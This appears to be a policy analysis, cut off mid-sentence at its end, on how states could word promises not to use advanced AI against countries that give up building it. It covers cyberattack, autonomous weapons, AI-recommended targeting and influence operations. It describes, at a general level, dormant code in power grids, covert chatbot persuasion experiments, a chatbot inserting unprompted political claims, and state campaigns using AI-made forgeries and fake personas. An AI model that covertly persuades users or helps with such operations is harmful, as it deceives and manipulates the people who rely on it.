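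The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation makes attacks cheaper but not more effective, and that in the long run it helps defenders more than attackers. This would reassure a state that has frontier AI. But a recipient has agreed to do without it, so it would have only older systems to defend against attacks by the assurer's newest AI.

### Three clauses and four cases

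Drafters could cover cyberattack at three breadths. In each clause below, "AI-enabled" means that AI agents more capable than the recipient may build carry out the act:

- The assurer shall make no AI-enabled use of force against the recipient.
- The assurer shall not carry out AI-enabled disruption of listed infrastructure in the recipient state.
- The assurer shall not carry out any AI-enabled intrusion into the recipient's networks.

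| Case | No use of force | No disruption of listed infrastructure | No intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents black out the recipient's capital for two days | Disputed, unless people die or equipment is destroyed | Covered | Covered |
| Agents wipe the records of the recipient's largest bank | Disputed | Covered if banks are listed | Covered |
| Agents leave dormant code in the power grid | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
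| The assurer's defensive agents scan the recipient's networks for hijacked machines | Not covered | Not covered, unless the scan breaks something | Depends on the meaning of "intrusion" |

The force clause adds little protection for the recipient. It is unclear whether it covers the two cases a government would fear most, and the Charter already forbids most of the acts it clearly covers. Dormant code might count as a threat of force if the assurer mentioned it during a dispute, but the recipient would have no claim as long as the assurer said nothing about it.

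The intrusion clause, by contrast, is too broad. It covers everything harmful, but it would also end AI-run spying on the recipient, including checks for secret data centres, which the assurer will not give up. American agencies may already rely on such tools. Just Security mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

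The intrusion clause would also catch some defensive operations. Criminals often attack through hijacked machines in third countries, so a defender has reason to look for such machines in the recipient state. A simple scan sends messages to computers on the internet and records which ones answer, without entering them. An agent that confirms a flaw by exploiting it does enter the computer. An automatic "hack-back" goes further, because the defensive system follows an attacker into the hijacked machine and disables it. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that to be lawful such a system would have to make complex legal and factual judgements by itself. An exception for defence would in principle keep the clause from catching these operations, but it could be very broad, because the American military has since 2018 described entering foreign networks to stop attacks at their source as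 "defending forward".

The infrastructure clause comes closest, and its one failure is easy to repair:

> The assurer shall not use AI agents to disrupt the recipient's power, water, health, communications or banking services, or to place or keep in the systems that run those services any code or access that could disrupt them.

This clause covers the blackout, the bank and the dormant code, but not ordinary scanning. It permits spying on ministries. It would rule out most AI-run spying inside banks, however, because a bank's main computers both hold secrets and run the service. An assurer that tracks terrorist money may therefore object to including banks on the list.

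### Proposals for restraint in 2026

Several writers proposed rules of this kind for the United States and China during 2026. *Before parity*, an essay written in the spring, when the United States seemed to have a temporary lead, is the most relevant to an assurance. It argues that Washington should restate its objection to Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure, commit itself to the same restraint, and get China to promise likewise in case a Chinese model one day surpasses America's. It also proposes letting selected Chinese firms test their software with Mythos under tight controls. Such help might be worth as much as the promise to a recipient without frontier AI, because the flaws it fixes stay fixed whatever the assurer later decides.

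Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published separate proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This guards against a war that nobody ordered, but it would not protect the target state from an attack ordered by a general. Jiang's proposal would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

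*When AI Runs the Operations* recommends that states affirm that existing norms on infrastructure and civilian targets apply equally to autonomous agents, and that they keep such agents away from nuclear command systems. It argues that a complete ban is unlikely because the agents are too useful.

Neither government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals when AsiaOne reported on them in September. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would not want official talks to attempt anything like them, and instead recommend a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiated commitments. The governments' first steps were closer to such an exchange. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the incident channel agreed in September restrain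 neither side and have no means of verification or enforcement.

These proposals also assume two rivals who can each hurt the other, whereas a recipient could not retaliate in kind.

### Why cyberattack belongs at the core

Cyberattack is the strongest candidate of the six acts for inclusion in any AI non-use assurance. Giving up advanced AI exposes the recipient more directly to cyberattack than to any of the other acts, because the models it has agreed not to build are the ones that would find and fix the holes in its networks. A cyberattack can do grave harm without clearly being a use of force, so the promise would add to what the UN Charter already prohibits. Some of the wording already exists, and every permanent member of the Security Council has accepted it in voluntary form. The assurer also gives up little in peacetime, since few governments have a legitimate reason to cut off the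 water supply of a country that has just agreed to stay behind in AI.

This argument is weakest on how much the assurer would give up. Military planners value the option of disabling an enemy's grid, and a recipient can become an enemy's ally. The exception for a recipient that joins a war against the assurer would have to apply here too. But code takes months to place, and planners would have to start from nothing when the war began, so some will think the assurer is giving up too much.

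### Whether the AI part can be isolated

A stronger objection is that, even if all this is right, the promise should not mention AI. Csernatoni and Pawlak observe that the abilities that make models useful for writing and analysing software also make them effective for attack. Suppose an assurer's model checks the software that runs power stations and lists its flaws. Engineers use the list to protect the assurer's own grid. Months later, an officer uses one of the flaws to enter the recipient's grid and opens the breakers by hand. No human team could have found the flaws without AI, yet the clause does not cover the attack because no AI agent carried it out. Counting the use of such a list as use of AI would bring back the everything-or-nothing problem, because every competent team will have used AI to look for flaws.

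The victim could not determine this either, because the decisive step in October was one person opening breakers. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that AI agents make it harder to tell even who was behind an operation, as machine-generated false signals multiply.

International law doesn't make the distinction. The Australian Army Research Centre treats autonomous cyber tools as instruments that people use and judges them mainly by the nature and extent of their effects.

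This objection succeeds for infrastructure, and the remedy is to delete "using AI agents" from the clause. If the clause forbids the assurer to disrupt the listed services "by cyber means", the officer with the list has broken it. The assurer also gives up attacks by human hackers, which it is already expected to do under the 2015 norm.

Deleting the mention of AI from the intrusion clause as well would make that clause unworkable, because no major power will promise to stop all computer spying on another country. Limiting the clause to AI makes the promise narrow enough to consider. The assurer might agree to limit how many of the recipient's networks its AI agents enter, while leaving its human spies unrestricted. Isolating AI's role would then be as difficult as before, but a mistake under this clause would mean a stolen file rather than a city without power.

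## Autonomous weapons and AI-directed force

A missile strike is much easier to notice than an intrusion into a computer network, but existing wording on AI in weapons only partly suits an AI non-use assurance. Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and those talks have produced a usable definition of an autonomous weapon. However, the promises governments have made or discussed concern human control over weapons, and a weapon under human control can still hit the state receiving the assurance.

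### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from a human operator. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes this definition and gives the American Phalanx as perhaps the best-known example. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun, mostly carried on warships, that has been in service since 1980. Without operator input, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, searches an area for enemy radars and dives at one when it finds it.

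A remotely piloted weapon differs from an autonomous one only in that a person chooses the target and decides to fire. The pilot of an armed drone may sit thousands of kilometres away, but makes both decisions while watching the camera feed.

AI decision-support software sorts intelligence and recommends targets, and people decide whether to attack them. Sari distinguishes this software from autonomous weapons because it informs decisions to use force but doesn't apply force itself.

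Operators usually give an autonomous weapon a target profile, such as "vehicles of this shape in this valley", and the weapon looks for something that matches. Sari points out that if choosing the profile counts as part of selecting the target, no weapon selects targets entirely by itself. An assurer could use this to argue that its munitions had not selected any targets in the recipient state, because an officer had already chosen trucks as the profile.

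### The Geneva text and the Pentagon directive

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a report by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition in paragraph 25. It covers weapons and other components that work together and are "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results and without a human operator stepping in.

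The group's chair put an interpretation on record before the group adopted the paragraph. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that whether the definition covers a system depends on its capability, not its design purpose or primary function. In response to the argument about trucks, he said that attackers who choose a particular formation of vehicles have selected a specific group of targets, but that a weapon still counts as autonomous if they choose only a class of objects and it determines which ones to hit.

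The Pentagon directive gives more weight to intention. Its separate category for semi-autonomous weapons covers those "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A loitering munition with two modes could therefore fall into different categories under the two texts. In the first mode, an officer marks one truck on a screen and the munition dives at it. In the second, the munition searches a valley and attacks any truck that fits a stored profile. If the army that owns it allows only the first mode, the Pentagon could call it semi-autonomous, because its owner intends it to hit only what an officer has marked. On the chair's reading it is autonomous, because it is capable of the second mode. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also contains the word "can", so an American lawyer could argue either way, but "intended" supports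 the semi-autonomous label.

Conversely, an automatic gun that could destroy only uncrewed drones would fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but not the Geneva one, because it could not kill anyone.

For a non-use assurance, the capability test is better for the recipient. Investigators who recover a munition's computer might be able to show that the munition could search for targets, but they could hardly show which mode its owner had intended to use. The disadvantage for the assurer is that a software update could turn much of its existing arsenal into weapons it had promised not to use.

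The Geneva wording may also cover too much. Earlier versions, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". The final text requires only that they operate together. The chair said the meaning was the same, but a post on EJIL: Talk! questions this. In a network of sensors and computers, a satellite that supplies data for one attack could become part of an autonomous weapon for that attack, and nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance. Two states drafting a promise could avoid this by using the earlier wording.

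The Pentagon's terms are also unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means and recommends an update. If an assurance simply referred to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the United States could change the meaning of its promise by revising the directive.

### Human control and non-use

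A pledge of human control limits how a state uses force, and a non-use assurance limits whom it uses force against, so a state can keep either promise while breaking the other. If an officer studies the recipient's port for a week and then orders a missile strike on it, the state has kept its pledge of human control but attacked a country it promised not to attack. If the same state lets an autonomous gun fire on a third country's aircraft, it may have broken the pledge of human control, but it has kept its assurance to the recipient.

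Human approval does not make the missiles any less harmful, but human control can still help the targeted state. It makes an attack that nobody ordered less likely, and it can limit the scale of an attack because officers who have to examine every target properly can approve only so many in a day. This limit disappears if software prepares the targets and officers approve them in seconds.

Simon Cleobury's proposal for "negative AI assurances" shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of promise. Cleobury, then head of arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, made it in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, a 2023 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He thought a comprehensive treaty on military AI was unlikely and wanted something states could agree on sooner.

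He modelled his plan on the nuclear assurances, which the Security Council has recognised in resolutions. The Council's five permanent members would first promise never to use AI in the command, control and communications of their nuclear weapons. In a resolution, the Council would then endorse these promises and ask the other nuclear-armed states to make them too. It would also call on all states to declare that they would never use AI in deciding to use force, and that humans would always be responsible for such decisions.

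The nuclear promises were assurances because they identified the states they protected. Cleobury's declarations would be useful commitments, but they protect no state in particular. A government could honour all of them while bombing a country that had given up frontier AI, as long as people made the decisions.

Read literally, the promise in Cleobury's plan never to use AI "in the decision-making process for the use of force" would also forbid software that recommends targets, which is more than the name of that part of the plan suggests. That would be a large concession, and Cleobury notes that the major powers may not want to commit to where the line on autonomy falls. They would probably rely on the milder half of the sentence, about human responsibility, which is compatible with almost any software. Cleobury also concedes that states can ignore Security Council resolutions.

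### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

After the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that "SI", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

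China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

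Even if the two governments keep to Bessent's version, it offers a third country very little. An officer who clicks "approve" is involved in the decision. A superpower may not consider a strike on a small country's port a "major" action, even if the strike would be a national disaster for that country. The understanding makes most sense as protection against software starting a war between the United States and China, and neither government promised to refrain from attacks.

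### What the Geneva conference decided

The same month, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what to do with their experts' work. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so any member can block a decision. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome.

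The conference left open whether any agreement will bind its members and how much human control it will require. The experts' report calls for human judgement and control, but governments interpret this differently. In September Russia told other members that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey put on record its view that the report does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

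Some proposals would restrict what weapons do as well as who controls them. ICRC (2026) asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A treaty with those rules would protect some of the recipient's people in a war, but it would still let another state start that war and attack the recipient's army with autonomous weapons.

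### AI that recommends targets

The definitions and pledges above deal mainly with weapons themselves, but the most advanced AI is more likely to be at headquarters. Sari notes that an autonomous weapon carries far less computing power than a deployed headquarters, so for the foreseeable future it will handle only the last steps of choosing a target, such as matching an object to a profile. A state that gives up frontier AI therefore has particular reason to worry about software that finds the targets.

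The United States used such software in its 2026 war with Iran. In March of that year, The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and drawing on Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI tools but did not name them. He said the tools could do in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

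The public does not know how many of the suggested targets the United States struck, how many suggestions officers rejected or how long they spent on each one. It is also unclear how many of the targets American analysts would have found without AI. Whether the strikes broke a promise about AI depends on these facts, which are all in the attacker's files.

Reports about Gaza suggest that human approval can be very brief. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told the magazine he spent about 20 seconds on each target. If his account is right, he approved those targets without having time to find most mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence.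 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites Israel's reported use of AI decision support in Gaza as an example of technology that an earlier Geneva draft would not cover. A promise limited to advanced AI might not have covered Lavender either, because it was not a frontier model.

### Three clauses

Drafters could cover armed force at three breadths:

- The assurer shall not use autonomous weapons against the recipient.
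- The assurer shall not attack any target in the recipient state that AI has selected.
- The assurer shall not use armed force in the recipient state if AI plays a substantial part in it.

| Case | No autonomous weapons | No AI-selected targets | No force with a substantial AI part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loitering munition searches the recipient's coast and destroys a radar | Covered | Covered | Covered |
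| Software suggests hundreds of targets, officers approve them and crewed aircraft bomb them | Not covered | Disputed | Covered |
| Officers choose a bridge, and AI plans the aircraft's routes, refuelling and timing | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| A pilot fires from a remotely piloted drone after AI has translated intercepted phone calls | Not covered | Not covered, unless the translation identified the target | Disputed |

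The strikes on Iran resemble the second case. From what is publicly known about Maven, its use would not breach the first clause, because Maven is not a weapon and people ordered the attacks. Its use would breach the third clause if the software contributed as much as The Washington Post reported.

The second clause depends on the difference between suggesting and selecting. Suppose software reduces fifty thousand buildings to three hundred, and officers strike two hundred of those. The state giving the assurance would say the officers selected the targets, and the state receiving it would say the software did. Sari describes armed forces as choosing targets by narrowing a large group of candidates in several stages, which supports both claims.

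Drafters could count a target as AI-selected whenever AI proposed it first. The state giving the assurance would then have to record where each target came from, and the state receiving it would have to inspect that record after a war or trust a neutral party to do so. The clause would also cover more targets over time, because once AI examines every satellite image before an analyst does, it will have proposed nearly every target first.

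The first clause is the clearest of the three, especially under the chair's reading of the Geneva definition. It should not be limited to frontier AI. A weapon like Phalanx doesn't need it, and a small model on a munition would usually fall below any threshold for advanced AI. Autonomous weapons may make a limited attack more tempting, because they could let a state send thousands of armed machines across a border without risking its soldiers or finding a pilot for each machine. The clause would offer real protection against this danger, but the assurer could still do the same damage with crewed aircraft, using AI to choose where to drop the bombs.

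### Why the third clause is almost a promise of non-aggression

Only the third clause would reliably cover AI used at headquarters, because it is broad enough to cover nearly everything an advanced military does. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of steps for attacking a target. They expect armed forces to add frontier models to their existing tools. An attack prepared with such software would involve AI in finding the target, choosing the weapon, planning the route and assessing the damage. Removing AI from one of these steps would not take the attack outside the clause if AI played a substantial part in the others.

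The assurer could use force against the recipient without breaking the third clause only if it had a separate command system without AI and staff who still knew how to plan a campaign by hand. A government is unlikely to maintain such a system just so that it can lawfully attack a country it has promised to protect. In practice, the clause would forbid the assurer to use armed force in the recipient state, or at least any force larger than a border skirmish.

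The third clause restricts a government almost as much as a promise not to attack the recipient by any means, so a government that would reject that promise should also reject the clause. One that rejects the promise but accepts the clause probably expects to argue later that AI's part in an attack was not substantial.

Armed force therefore belongs in the part of the assurance that does not mention AI. That part would stop protecting the recipient once an exception applied, such as the one for wars the recipient joins.

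A clause on autonomous weapons is most useful in those wars. The assurer will not agree to fight without its best systems, but it might agree not to use autonomous weapons to target people in the recipient's territory, even in self-defence. This would apply the ICRC's proposed ban to one country. The assurer could still use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and tanks. The recipient's civilians would be less likely to be killed by an autonomous weapon that misidentified them as soldiers, but they could still be killed in strikes on targets that software suggested and an officer approved too quickly.

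## Influence operations

An influence operation changes what people in another country believe or do, whereas a missile or malware damages things. A promise not to use advanced AI against another state has to distinguish an ambassador who writes a newspaper column from an intelligence service that invents a thousand citizens to post the same argument. Otherwise, it will either forbid diplomacy or permit the fake citizens.

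### Four kinds of influence

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide their identity or intentions. The definition runs together hiding the source and lying about the facts, which can occur separately. A state broadcaster can lie under its own name, and a fake local newspaper can print only true stories. Drafters would do better to keep them apart, with open persuasion at one end of the scale and interference with voting at the other:

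| Kind | Example | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | An embassy publishes a signed column against a new tariff | Ordinary diplomacy |
| Covert persuasion | A foreign ministry secretly pays bloggers to make the same argument | Common and resented, but rarely called unlawful |
| Deception about facts | A forged recording has a minister insulting voters | Disputed |
| Interference with voting | Messages send voters to the polls on the wrong day | The clearest case of wrongful intervention |

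Real operations often belong in several rows. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls combined a stolen identity with an attempt to keep people from voting. An American political consultant had commissioned them, but a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

### The rule against intervention

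International law forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs. The International Court of Justice (1986) gave the best-known statement of this rule in its judgment on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. An intervention is wrongful if it bears on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and if it uses coercion. Interference in an election easily meets the first condition.

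Coercion does not have to involve force. The Court held that merely giving the Contras money was intervention, although it was not a use of force. Strictly humanitarian aid was lawful whatever the recipients' politics.

The Court called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it. *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (Milanovic, 2023) notes that neither states nor scholars have agreed on a definition since, and quotes the Pentagon's general counsel, who called the concept "undertheorized and underdeveloped". Governments do agree about extreme cases. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser said that manipulating another country's election results would clearly violate the rule against intervention.

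### Whether voters can be coerced without knowing it

Milanovic argues that lawyers have been using "coercion" to mean two different things. In coercion as extortion, a state threatens to harm another unless it meets a demand. In coercion as control, a state takes away another's ability to carry out its own choices, and the victim may never find out.

Secret manipulation cannot be extortion, because nobody can give in to a demand they have not heard, but it might be coercion in the sense of control. The recipient's voters lose control of an election's result if the assurer's agents alter the vote count (which is also a cyberattack) or if a false message keeps voters at home on election day. A lie about a candidate is harder to classify, because voters who believe it still cast the votes they want to cast.

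In *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, Wheatley argues that a fake news operation is coercive if it is designed to make the electorate vote differently. Wheatley describes coercion as a sequence in which one state sets out to make another act in a particular way, uses a threat, force or "coercive manipulation" to do so, and the other state then acts as intended.

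Propaganda fits this sequence badly. A forged video doesn't make an election result certain, and investigators can seldom show that one decided the result. Another worry is that if deceiving voters coerces their state, a foreign minister who exaggerates the benefits of a trade deal before a referendum may have coerced it too.

Deception does not become coercion because it is harder to resist. Defenders of the wider view can point out that people can resist a threat they know about but not a deception they have not noticed, and that is a good reason to condemn deception. But the law of treaties already treats the two separately. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a state can escape a treaty that another state obtained by fraud, and a separate article deals with treaties obtained by threats or force.

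*Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* (Ohlin, 2017) avoids the problem by treating election interference as a violation of self-determination, a people's right to choose its own political future. This better explains why it is wrong for outsiders to pose as citizens. An outsider who does so takes part in a decision that belongs to the voters, even if everything the outsider writes is true.

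There is no consensus on when disinformation is coercive, if it ever is, according to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. The post also calls it regrettable that countries of the Global South are largely absent from the debate. Those countries include many possible recipients of an AI non-use assurance. Governments have to act without a consensus. Lipovský notes that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election because of foreign interference.

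Two states can promise not to engage in specific conduct, such as forging a minister's voice, without settling the legal argument over what counts as coercion. A state alleging a breach would then not have to prove that the forgery coerced anyone.

### What experiments show about AI persuasion

How much such a promise is worth depends partly on how well AI persuades. In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model moved people almost 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent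 of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. Its advantage seems to come from volume, because it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching when it was limited to a human's speed and message length. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later.

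AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this on 14,779 British adults. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition, with their own name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. AI may therefore be more useful to a foreign government that wants to inflame an existing quarrel than to one that wants to change minds.

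In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot for several weeks. For one group, the chatbot then argued covertly for eight weeks against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject arose naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

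Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the payment, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the researchers could not distinguish the 1-point shift from zero. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the subject. Those who did usually saw only a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

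This result matters to a recipient because its citizens will probably rely on chatbots made in the assurer's country. Such a chatbot can push a political message. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. The experiment suggests that a subtler attempt would be harder to notice but would achieve little.

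The study by Velez and colleagues does not rule out a larger effect, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a government could have a company train a model to persuade. They also studied one policy that few people feel strongly about, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they warn that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

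### What real campaigns achieved

OpenAI rates the influence campaigns it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Most score low, and none of the five that the company exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 reached the low end of level 3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

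Two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, did much better. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

The Russian operators used the Social Research Center as a front, a supposed think tank in Latin America whose leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They spread a faked recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released another, in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to issue a denial.

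The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of the articles. The operators' AI-generated social media comments attracted few likes or replies.

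A high score on the scale is evidence that a story spread, but not that it changed anyone's vote. AI also played a smaller part than the headlines implied. ChatGPT helped to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, as well as updates for the operators' bosses, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). But local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, did most of the think tank's research. OpenAI wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The company sees only how people use its own products, so campaigns that rely on other models may look different.

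In the experiments, AI persuaded people through long conversations full of factual claims, but the two campaigns that spread furthest used false identities and forgeries, which AI made cheaper to produce. A promise that covered only persuasive chatbots would therefore not have applied to either campaign.

### China's wording and the Western objection

China proposed broad language on this subject in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation, intervening in other countries' internal affairs" and for endangering their social order or sovereignty.

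The idea that information can be used against another state is older than modern AI. In 1981 the UN General Assembly declared that states have a duty to abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" aimed at interfering in another state. Most Western governments voted against the declaration. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an international code of conduct for information security. Its signatories would have cooperated to curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". A revised version in 2015 added that people's rights offline must also be protected online, but kept the concern with political and social stability.

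The sponsors' argument from sovereignty deserves consideration. Their code would also have barred states from using "core technologies" and other advantages to threaten the political security of others. A country that has given up frontier AI fears exactly that, and its government may also doubt that powerful states will restrain themselves. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had secretly run a social media campaign in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine.

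Western governments object that a state allowed to suppress information for the sake of "stability" can suppress almost anything. In 2013 Britain told the UN that it did not accept even the term "information security" in this context, because governments could use it to legitimise controls on freedom of expression beyond those that human rights agreements allow. American officials made similar objections. Under the 2011 wording, a government could describe a report about its treatment of a minority as support for secessionism and ask other states to help stop it.

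China's record partly supports the critics. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI saw signs of a much larger effort to suppress dissent, including abroad.

The two sides disagree mainly about content, because China and Russia want to judge a message partly by its effect on a country's stability. A promise can avoid that dispute by forbidding a method, such as faking a president's speech with AI, since states can establish that the president never gave the speech without deciding whether it is subversive. Both sides already regulate this method at home. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to disclose deepfakes.

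### Narrow, middle and broad clauses

The narrowest useful clause would protect only the vote, and the broadest would rule out AI in every attempt to influence the recipient:

- The assurer shall not use AI to interfere with the recipient's voting systems or procedures.
- The assurer shall not use AI for covert impersonation aimed at the recipient's public or officials.
- The assurer shall not use AI to influence the recipient's public, officials or elections.

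| Case | Voting only | Covert impersonation | Any influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assurer's state broadcaster runs a chatbot, under its own name, that defends the assurer's foreign policy | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The assurer's intelligence service releases a faked recording of the recipient's president resigning | Not covered, unless it misleads people about voting | Covered | Covered |
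| A human-rights group with a grant from the assurer uses AI to write a campaign about the recipient's prisons | Not covered | Not covered, if the group is genuine | Covered, if the grant makes it the assurer's campaign |

Like a bare promise "not to use AI", the broad clause is unworkable because it would forbid diplomacy once embassies draft everything with AI. It would also give the recipient's government a treaty right to complain about the prison campaign, which is what Western governments feared from the information security codes. AI makes such campaigns more effective as well as cheaper. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

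Governments would give up little by agreeing to the voting clause, because hardly any could argue that it needs to be free to send another country's voters to the wrong polling station, so the clause doesn't need to mention AI. But it would not have covered either of the campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October.

The middle clause covers most of what the recipient should fear, though it needs some changes. For example, governments sometimes hide their support for dissidents to keep them out of prison, and a ban on all hidden backing would end that support. Drafters could instead ask who decides what the group publishes. A genuine group that writes its own material would then be exempt, even if its grant is secret. The clause would still cover the Social Research Center, because the people who controlled it were hiding behind an invented director.

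The clause also misses a chatbot that appears neutral but follows secret government instructions, because the chatbot impersonates nobody. The clause should not be limited to advanced AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used extra training to raise the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a leading commercial model of 2024. A threshold set at what the recipient may build would exclude models like that one.

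A better version would be:

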